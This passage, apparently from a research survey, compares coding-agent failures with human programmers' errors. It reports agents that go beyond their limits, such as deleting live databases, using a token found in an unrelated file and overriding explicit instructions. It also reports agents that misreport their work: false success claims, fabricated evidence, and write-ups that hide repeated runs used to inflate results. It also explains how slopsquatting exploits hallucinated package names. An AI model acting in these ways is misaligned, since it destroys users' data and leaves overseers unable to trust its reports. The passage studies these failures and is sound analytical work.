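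Pull requests from agents seem to get less scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Mistakes that a reviewer would catch in a human colleague's code may therefore be merged and need a follow-up fix. Their own data only partly support this explanation. Overall, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within the same project, those with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes both draw more comments and need more fixes.

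Reverts and follow-up fixes also reflect different kinds of problems. Reverting a commit removes all of it, which makes sense when the change was a bad idea or broke the whole program. A smaller fault is easier to correct while keeping the change, especially when an agent can write the correction in minutes. Agents' code could therefore have fewer reverts and more follow-up fixes.

Results also depend on whose repairs a study counts. The rough SZZ measure in the census counts only bug fixes by humans. By this measure, Claude Code's commits preceded bug fixes only 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict, and the figures for OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56. Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence against the idea that agents introduce more defects. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents wrote most of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests. Humans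 wrote only 27.4% of them, compared with 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests.

If the same pattern holds for commits, and agents and people introduce faults equally often, then agents' share of the faults in a count of human repairs would be lower than expected. Where agents write only a small part of the code, it would be about 0.274 / 0.891 = 0.31 times their expected share, which is close to the actual ratio of 0.33 for Claude Code. It is a large assumption that the pattern carries over, because the shares come from pull requests and mostly from other agents. Still, the actual ratio is compatible with agents being no more reliable than people.

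Agents and people also do different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus report that new features make up 43.0% of agents' pull requests and 29.4% of people's in the collection that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used. New features add code that nobody has used yet, so they probably need more early repairs. But 55.4% of Claude Code's commits mention bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, agents' most common tasks included documentation, which rarely introduces a bug. None of the comparisons in the table matched agents and people by type of task.

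Patch size explains less. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no significant overall difference in the number of lines that agents and people changed, and agents edited only slightly fewer files. Size may matter more for individual agents. OpenHands is the only agent in the census with more reverts than people, and in a small sample its commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. Khosravani and Mockus suggest another reason for the reverts, that people often use OpenHands in new projects, where more of the commits are experiments.

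The pull request results are the hardest to reconcile because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues both used the AIDev collection. Wrong labels from SZZ would shrink a difference between agents and people but would not normally reverse it. Chance could explain part of the conflict, since three of the four differences Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found were not statistically significant. The rest could come from the restriction to Python, the mix of tasks or the 30-day limit on follow-up fixes.

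The follow-up study gives the most direct evidence of the three because it checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change and compared agents with people in the same projects. It supports the conclusion that, in the first half of 2025, agents' pull requests were somewhat more likely than human ones to need repair soon after being merged. It doesn't show that agents' code contains more bugs in the long run, or that the same is true of later agents.

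### What goes wrong in a faulty fix

Agents' fixes show each of the common human faults. The three Django patches were incomplete because they failed on an input the official fix could handle, like the patch that repaired only half of find's date searches. The weaker agents that Nashid and colleagues tested caused regressions. The Terminal-Bench agent believed it lacked permission and built its shared folder in the wrong place, a workaround that left the real task undone.

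The evidence is less clear on whether agents make these faults in the same proportions. Regressions made up more than half of the wrong patches in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, but Abujadallah and colleagues recorded only one breaking change among 306 rejected agent fixes. The difference is probably due to how the researchers found the faults. Böhme and colleagues checked every patch for anything it might have broken, while a maintainer who closes a pull request doesn't need to list all its problems. Some of the 21 failed builds and tests were probably regressions too.

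Programmers and agents also seem to work in similar circumstances. The programmers who worked on find and grep had a bug report, unfamiliar code and a test to pass, much like an agent starting a task. In both cases, far more patches passed the visible tests than were correct. An agent also starts each task without a long-standing maintainer's memory of the project, so it may resemble the newcomers whom Yin and colleagues describe. These similarities make faulty fixes a better candidate for a humanlike failure than fixation, though nobody has yet varied the tests or the familiarity of the code and measured the effect on both groups.

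About 35% of the plausible human patches for find and grep were wrong, compared with about 20% of the agent patches that SWE-ABS retested. These rates don't yet show whether humans or agents write better fixes. Each human patch had passed a single test before two experts searched it for faults, whereas the agent patches had passed the benchmark's own tests and were then checked only with more tests. The bugs, programs and programming languages also differed.

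Researchers could use Devin to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the workflow on code in working projects. Devin is the only agent that appears in large numbers in both the pull requests and the commits, and Khosravani and Mockus found 3,657 repositories where it appears in both. In those repositories, researchers could follow its pull requests and direct commits for the same length of time, match them by task and size, and count repairs by humans or agents. If the pull requests needed more repairs, the difference would come from how developers use and check the agent, since the model and the projects would be the same.

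## Destructive actions and ignored instructions

A faulty patch does no harm until someone merges it, and a developer can usually revert it afterwards. Suppose instead that the agent working on the calendar library finishes its fix, then deletes a folder that it assumes holds only its own test scripts. The folder also holds a week of a developer's uncommitted work. The deletion takes effect before anyone can review it, and the project's history has no copy to restore.

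A destructive action is a command that removes or overwrites data or systems and is hard to undo. It doesn't require faulty code, because a command that is routine in one folder can do serious damage in another. But faulty code can also lead to a destructive action, as when an agent writes a faulty script and runs it on live files.

### An engineer on the wrong server

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted most of its live database while trying to repair a copy of it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the accident step by step.

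GitLab had two database servers. The primary, db1, did all the work, and the secondary, db2, kept a copy in case the primary failed. That evening, spam and a background job put a heavy load on db1. The job was removing an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. The copy on db2 fell too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to wipe it and copy everything again from db1. After they wiped it, the copying tool seemed to hang, even when they changed two settings on db1. The tool was behaving normally and waiting for db1 to start sending data. The documentation didn't make this clear, and a colleague who could have told them wasn't there.

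At about 23:30 UTC, one engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files on db2 that were blocking the tool. He meant to delete the database directory there but ran the command on db1. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it. By then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left, according to notes GitLab (2017) published the next day. GitLab also wrote that before the copying problems began, he had planned to sign off for the night, and that frustration was setting in.

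The regular backups turned out not to exist. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. The receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting those errors. GitLab recovered only because the same engineer had happened to take a snapshot for a test about six hours earlier. Restoring it took around 18 hours. The company estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

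Deleting the directory on the wrong server was a slip, like typing a command into the wrong window. But the engineer ran the command because of a mistake, his wrong theory about leftover files. Running it on db2, as he intended, would have done no damage because db2 had already lost its data, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

GitLab planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It preferred this and better recovery to blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command would protect against only one of many ways to lose data.

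### Four deletions by agents

The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025 said it acted after seeing that the database appeared empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes it as saying that it then ran "npm run db:push" without permission. A script with that name typically changes a database's structure to match the code. SaaStr, the company Lemkin founded, admits that it never expected the preview and live versions of its app to share one database.

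Accounts conflict on what Lemkin warned the agent not to do. SaaStr says he told it eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the eleven warnings seem to be about inventing fake data. In both accounts, the agent made changes even though he had told it to leave the code alone.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the account of the company's founder, Crane. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated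 to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single request removed the live database and the backups stored with it.

Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request but disputes other details. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the website didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway, which also keeps separate copies for disasters, later recovered the data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a 27 April post, which Tom's Hardware reproduced. Press reports also contain errors. For example, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that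 Anthropic operates Cursor.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), summarised a developer's Reddit post for a Russian security news site. According to the post, in July 2026 the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds, but the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared altogether because the project's outdated rebuild instructions didn't include them. The agent stopped to check for damage and then told the developer what it had done. Much of the data was restored from backups and other sources.

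In September 2026, another developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on Windows. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Of the 55,550 deletions it logged, the developer attributed 7,332 to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the losses, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the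 Reddit post has since been deleted.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

| Incident | Closest category | Time taken | Sign of danger | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | Slip, following a mistake | A second or two | The server's name | Snapshot six hours old |
| Replit, July 2025 | Violation | Not reported | A freeze and repeated instructions | Rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Mistake and violation | Nine seconds | A token made for other work | Hosting company's own copies |
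| Shadow database, July 2026 | Slip or mistake | About ten minutes | The name of the option | Partial |
| Junctions, September 2026 | Mistake | 103 seconds | Links inside the old copy | No current copy elsewhere |

The September deletion is the easiest to classify. Deleting everything in a folder and its subfolders is a standard method, but it fails when one of the subfolders is actually a link. Ko and Myers would call this a rule breakdown, and a person could easily have written the same script.

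The July case could be either a slip or a mistake. If the agent knew that Prisma wipes the shadow database but supplied the wrong address, the error resembles a slip. If it didn't know, the plan itself was wrong, which makes the error a mistake. The text the agent generated just before the command might show which it was.

At PocketOS, the agent said afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the deletion was a mistake. The agent also said it had broken its rules, but the rule it quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are commands to the system that stores a project's history, and the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. It violated the purpose of that rule but not its wording, although it also quoted an instruction never to guess. Using a token from an unrelated file is harder to excuse than the wrong guess, because it went beyond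 the access the task required.

Some agent failures look just like typing errors. Docker, a company that makes tools for running software, describes a case in which Claude generated a command to delete three project folders and added "~/", the user's entire home directory, at the end. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent apologised with "Sorry, typo". Agents don't type on a keyboard, so the resemblance is only in form. The best test for this kind of error is whether the agent named the right target in its plan and a different one in its command.

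### Speed, access and warning signs

A human can destroy data as quickly as an agent, because computers delete files quickly whoever gives the command. The engineer lost nearly 300 GB in seconds. He noticed the error while the command was still running, whereas the agent in September reported its error only after its script had finished. But a programmer who left a script running unattended would also find out only after it had finished.

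Abdelwahab argues that after an error, a person stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. The incidents only partly support this. The Replit agent first reported that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it, without admitting responsibility. But the agents in July and September, which used newer models, stopped and told the developer. Abdelwahab also writes that a person running a command knows why. GitLab's engineer did know why he was deleting a directory, but he was mistaken about which server he was on.

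Access matters in all five cases. GitLab's engineer needed to be able to delete a database directory for his work that night. The developer in July gave the agent direct access to the live database. Replit's setup gave its agent the same access without Lemkin realising. Only the PocketOS agent went looking for access that nobody had meant to give it.

Four of the five deletions came after something blocked the work: a copying tool that hung, a database that appeared empty, credentials that didn't match, and a script that couldn't update a mirror. Perhaps both people and agents are more likely to try something drastic when they are stuck. If so, their failures would occur under similar conditions as well as take similar forms. But obstacles are common in programming, and the great majority don't end in a deletion. To test the idea, researchers could give programmers and agents the same repair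 job on a disposable system, with a tool that either works or hangs silently, and count how often each group deletes something it should have kept.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data, because people post about disasters but not about the many sessions in which nothing happened, and the total number of sessions is unknown. Three of the four agents ran Claude models, but that may only be because many developers use them. There is no comparable rate for human programmers either, and companies rarely describe their accidents as openly as GitLab did.

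### What developers object to

Logs of ordinary sessions give a better idea of how common such problems are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues, covers 20,574 sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

A language model sorted the episodes into seven forms. The table also shows how common each form was when developers used the agent in a code editor and when they used it in a terminal.

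| Form | What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
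| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or system | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes fall under more than one form. The shares probably overstate constraint violations relative to faulty code, since a developer is likely to object when an agent breaks a rule she has just stated but may silently correct a small coding error.

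Many of the violations were minor. Agents kept asking for confirmation after a developer had told them to stop, or turned a small change to one database column into a full reorganisation. A few violations involved destructive commands. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's changes replaced the store of user accounts, which destroyed existing data, and its later changes would have done so again. Tang and colleagues use this episode to illustrate constraint violations, but they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, so the first deletion may not have broken any stated rule.

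Overreach often begins with a developer's question. In one case, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Human colleagues also misread such questions, though they would probably reply before editing the slides. In 39.29% of the episodes with overreach, the agent also misread what the developer wanted.

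### How much damage the episodes did

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. For example, one agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work, and another finalised a release without confirmation.

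Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in every 1,900. This is closer to a rate than anything in the incident reports, but it is very rough. The model's severity labels matched the experts' final labels only 64% of the time, and with so few cases, a few wrong labels would change the result considerably. The sessions also came from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the count leaves out anyone who lost data and ended the session without complaining.

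Damaging episodes affected outside systems more often when developers used agents from a terminal (7.82%) than in an editor (1.60%). Tang and colleagues think this is because terminal agents do a wider range of work, such as releasing software and calling other services. The two groups of developers also used different agents for different tasks, so the terminal itself may not be the cause.

Only 9.33% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Agents probably correct themselves more often than this, because an agent that repairs its own error before anyone complains usually leaves no episode to count. The outcome of the other 90.67% is unknown, and many of those problems may have been solved after the conversation ended, since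 developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

The rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Violations didn't necessarily become more frequent, since they may have declined more slowly than other problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code more than it rewards respect for a developer's constraints, because correctness is easier to measure. In support of this, constraint violations occurred in the same sessions as faulty code less often than chance would predict, so the two may be separate weaknesses.

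### Why people break rules

James Reason distinguishes routine violations, which have become habits because they save effort and nobody objects, from exceptional violations, which people commit in unusual circumstances. People usually break rules to get the job done, and pressure can strengthen that motive, as when customers are waiting for an urgent fix.

The PocketOS agent appears to fit the motive, since it removed an obstacle in a way that its instructions discouraged. But it is unclear whether an agent is ever under pressure in the relevant sense. It doesn't get tired or worry about customers, and the late night at GitLab has no obvious equivalent. Training that rewards finished tasks could have a similar effect by making a model more likely to do whatever completes the task, but the incident reports can't show that it did.

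Habit offers a closer parallel between agents and programmers. Tang and colleagues found that in 4.91% of constraint violations, a default behaviour overrode the developer's instructions. One agent, told to keep a script minimal, added checks for unusual cases in data that had already been validated. Such checks are normally good practice, and an experienced programmer may also add them without thinking. The similarity is in form, though, because the programmer's habit comes from years of work and the agent's from training.

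HSE recommends explaining why a rule exists. Researchers could test this remedy on both agents and programmers by giving only the rule in half of the trials and the rule with its reason in the other half. If explanations reduced violations in both groups, that would be some evidence that agents and programmers break rules under similar conditions.

### Forgotten, misread or overridden

When an agent ignores an instruction, it may have forgotten it, misread it or overridden it. In people, these would be a lapse, a mistake and a violation. Repeating the instruction should help if the agent forgot it, and clearer wording should help if the agent misread it, but an agent may still override an instruction that is clear and repeated.

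Tang and colleagues' labels for causes only partly explain why these failures happen. They attribute 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, where the agent failed to carry forward earlier parts of the conversation. In one case, the agent deleted a file that the developer had asked it to keep. They attribute 15.36% to unclear or incomplete instructions and 2.44% to defaults overriding a constraint. The largest cause, at 36.49%, is "instruction-following failure", which covers cases where the agent received a clear instruction but did not follow it, and no more specific cause applied. It accounts for 73.68% of constraint violations. This label rules out vague wording as the cause, but otherwise mostly restates that the agent did not follow the instruction.

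To find out why an agent ignored an instruction, a researcher with the full trajectory could first check whether the instruction was still in the model's input. Long sessions can exceed the model's input limit, and the software running the agent may then drop or summarise older messages. If the instruction was gone, the agent had literally forgotten it. If it was still there, the model may have given it too little weight, which should happen more often the further back the instruction is and less often after a reminder.

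A researcher could check whether an agent misread an instruction or overrode it by copying the run just before the forbidden command and asking the copy what the instruction rules out. Asking in the original run would remind the agent of the rule. A wrong answer would suggest misreading. If the copy answers correctly but the original run still breaks the rule, overriding becomes more likely, especially if agents often break the rule when it blocks the task but rarely when they have a permitted way to finish.

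Crane mentions a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then immediately ran more commands. It is hard to see how the agent could have forgotten or misread such a short instruction. But a Cursor employee blamed a bug in the feature that is supposed to enforce such limits, which would make the software around the model at least partly responsible.

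The evidence from PocketOS is weaker. After the deletion, the agent quoted one of its rules word for word, so the rule was probably still in its input when it sent the request, which makes simple forgetting less likely. The agent said it had "guessed" when Crane asked for an explanation, but that is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's talk of panic. The text the model generated just before the request would be more informative, particularly whether it mentioned the rule or the possibility that the volume held live data.

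## Invented packages, false reports and gamed tests

Coding agents sometimes try to install packages that don't exist, report success on work that failed, and write code that passes a test without solving the problem. Each of these failures has a possible human counterpart, though they seem stranger than an accident like a deleted database. Programmers also misremember names, give their managers too favourable a picture, and aim for whatever measure their employer uses to judge them.

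### How a model invents a package

Developers install most outside code by name, as packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Suppose the agent working on the calendar library needs public holidays for several countries and generates a command to install a plausibly named package that nobody has ever published. Researchers call this a package hallucination. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also applies the term to packages first registered after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about them.

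A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each one by how probable it is given the text so far. After an install command, a probable continuation is a package name that fits the topic and follows the usual naming conventions. Often this is a real package that appeared many times in the training data, but nothing in the process checks the name against the registry. Function names go wrong in the same way. The leap-year function in Python's built-in calendar module is called "isleap", but Python programmers usually put underscores between words, so a model could easily generate "is_leap" instead.

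The wrong name can also come from text written by people. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package informally, or by the name programs use to import it, which can differ from its name in the registry. Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so they may pick up the same wrong name.

Churilov used newer models to repeat a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which had generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original study, an average of 5.2% of the package names from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. Churilov put the same questions, nearly 40,000 in all, to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries. The share of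 nonexistent names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the leading ones.

The lowest rate had not improved on the original study, in which GPT-4 Turbo was at 3.6%. The newer models may even have had an advantage, because the questions had been public since January 2025 and could have been in their training data.

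For many questions that produce a false package name, that name is the model's usual answer. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 such questions and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%.

This explains why making the output less random helps only a little. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, which invented 24.7% of their Python packages under normal settings. The rate fell to 19.3% when the models always chose the most probable next piece of text, and to 11.5% when the software retrieved reference material and added it to the model's input.

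### Why recurring names are a security risk

An invented package name normally does little harm, because the install command fails. But anyone can register most unused names. If an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models often invent, the command succeeds and the code can run on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. A name is more useful to an attacker if models invent it repeatedly, because it could then reach many developers. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so a single registration could affect users of several companies' models.

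According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one of these recurring false names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of the downloads may have come from automated programs that copy or scan new packages.

Few people seem to have exploited these names so far. Of the 2,282 false names that Churilov collected, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve names, so most of the others may be harmless. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for those six months, and only one of them was registered. That is about the same rate as for the unpublished names, although the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

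### Invented and misremembered names

Attackers were exploiting programmers' mistakes with package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. Churilov cites a catalogue of thousands of such attacks. Of the 104 shared false names, 54 were also one character away from a registered package's name. The registries hold millions of names, so some of these near matches will be coincidences.

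Inventing a package name is more like misremembering one than mistyping it. A programmer who misremembers a package's name may type it perfectly and get an error message, because the package doesn't exist. She then looks up the right name. An agent that runs the command gets the same message and can do the same. Churilov tested models that could neither run commands nor search, so the rates measure how often models suggest false names. Agents that check their suggestions should install far fewer.

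Invented names therefore match a human error in form. The conditions also seem to match in part, since people and models both make the error when they rely on memory, and looking names up helps both. An editor that completes names from a list does this lookup for programmers. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes something similar for models, a program that monitors package names as the model generates them. The causes probably differ, although people and models may both be filling a gap in memory with something that sounds right.

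There is still a good argument for calling the failure novel. A programmer who gets an error message will probably remember the right name next week. A model starts its next session without the correction unless someone saves it, and may suggest the same false name to another developer. This makes the security risk new, because attackers can keep exploiting the false names. Within a single session, though, an invented name looks much like a misremembered one.

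The comparison lacks a human error rate. Researchers could ask programmers to write install commands from memory for the same questions, then ask them again a week later without correcting their mistakes. If the programmers repeated most of their false names, repeating uncorrected mistakes would not distinguish models from people.

### Success reports that the evidence contradicts

An agent usually finishes by reporting what it did, and the developer may read only that report. The report can be wrong because the agent's checks missed a fault, as a programmer's checks often do. It can also contradict results already in the agent's input, which looks more like concealment.

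Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected to something an agent did, but developers can object only to what they notice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from *SWE-chat* with the records of the agents' work, whether or not a developer had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They also counted claims that turned out to be true if the agent had no basis for its certainty.

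Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it against a stand-in for the program that would run it. The test passed, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run against the previous version because the new one had not started. Both agents had done the work and had real results, but drew conclusions that those results didn't support.

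Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, searched runs by an agent based on GPT-4o for cases in which it submitted a patch even though its final check showed signs that the bug remained. In one, the agent was fixing a function that gave some rows of data a probability of zero for every category. After the edit, its test script still printed warnings and rows of zeros, but the agent concluded that the zeros were gone, deleted the script and submitted the patch. In another, the agent's edit caused its test script to crash, but the agent dismissed the crash as a separate bug.

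Zhang and colleagues cut each of these runs off just after the last check and gave the history to other models to choose the next step. Another language model judged the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mishandled the failure in 18.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 31.1% and GPT-4o mini in 40.4%, mostly by treating the bug as fixed or submitting the patch. Every case came from a run that had already gone wrong in this way, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The judge agreed with human ratings only about 76% of the time in a sample that covered all parts of the benchmark.

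### False reports from newer models

More recent models still report success on failed work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 requests that built on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests decided whether each step succeeded. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it listed specific problems but stopped anyway.

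The table shows how much a report of success with no stated problems was worth.

| Model | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed after a report of success with no stated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

For the Claude models, such a report made failure noticeably less likely. For Grok 4.7, it carried almost no information.

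Many of these reports were probably mistakes. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote software for laying out web pages and passed every public test, but got the size of one type of element wrong. The public tests included two checks of how such elements are laid out, whereas the hidden tests included 22. A programmer who had passed the same public tests might also have reported success. (Even without a written report, a submitted patch can give a false impression. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs on SWE-bench, including those it got wrong.)

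In other cases, the agent had evidence of the failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that agents failed to complete correctly. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in the official grading had also failed the last time its result appeared in the agent's output. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that agents usually dismissed their own failing tests. Dismissing a failure can be reasonable, because projects often contain tests that were already broken, but the agent had first checked for this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of 321 such cases.

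Some false reports include made-up evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication started at or after the point from which the run never recovered, so it usually followed the failure rather than causing it.

### Research write-ups that leave out the bad news

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The target was the gain from a method in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved about 15% of that gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's method did not improve performance.

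Both write-ups suggested more success than this. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In its write-up, Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work.

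Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The write-ups contained few direct falsehoods but left out what a reader most needed to know. This makes them more like human reports on troubled projects than outright false claims are.

### The mum effect

Software staff are often reluctant to report that a project is in trouble, a tendency researchers call the mum effect. Keil, Smith and colleagues note in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* that when large projects go wrong, senior managers may not fully understand the situation for weeks, months or even years.

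Researchers have studied the causes by asking people to imagine themselves on a failing project and measuring their willingness to report it. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much harm the project's failure would do, among other things. *Reporting bad news on software projects*, an experiment in the United States and South Korea, studied the wish to save face by varying whether participants could shift the blame.

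In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) found that who was responsible for a fault and how urgent the situation was could both affect whether people were willing to report it. Their results suggest that a client's employee may be more likely to report a problem when an outside supplier caused it, as long as the supplier can't hide it completely. Managers may also get more reports by stressing that there is little time left to correct faults before delivery.

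Whether people stay silent depends partly on who will take the blame. An agent has no job or reputation to protect, and there is no good evidence that it fears blame. A shortage of time doesn't seem to explain its false reports either. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, agents cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of failed steps, and most models usually had more than an hour left.

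Incentives may still play a part through training. Yang and colleagues point out that correct code and confident claims of completion are easier to reward than accurate reporting. If a language model grades the work and relies on the agent's report, training can reward the report instead of the work. They describe two cases from other kinds of AI system. One model, trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from the judging model rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON learned to append statements that its own answers were helpful or perfect, so its developers added a principle against judging its own performance.

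### Mistakes and concealment

False reports that rest on weak checks are probably humanlike. Programmers also announce fixes too early, as the Pac-Man programmer did when her camera angle hid the bug. The conditions look similar too, because the available check didn't show the failure in either case. *MIRAGE-Bench* overstates the difference when it describes agents' unsupported assumptions as rarely seen in human decisions, because Zhang and colleagues compared models with one another and did not give the same cases to people.

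Fabricated evidence is a better candidate for a new kind of failure. The mum effect mainly involves staying silent about bad news, whereas a fabricated test result is a false claim. Agents also make such claims when nobody has threatened them with blame, so the conditions seem different.

But this difference may be smaller than it looks. A contractor whose payment depends on a favourable status report has a reason to exaggerate, even if nobody will blame him for a failure. If an agent's training rewarded claims of success, its false reports would arise under the same condition as the contractor's, a reward for good news, even though the agent felt no fear and received its reward long before the task.

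Researchers could test this by giving agents and programmers a project with a known fault. The fault would be in their own code in half of the trials and in someone else's in the other half. If both groups reported the fault less often when it was their own, that would suggest that false reports and the mum effect depend on the same conditions. If only the programmers' reporting changed, the agents' failure to report faults would need a different explanation.

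### How rewards for passing tests can go wrong

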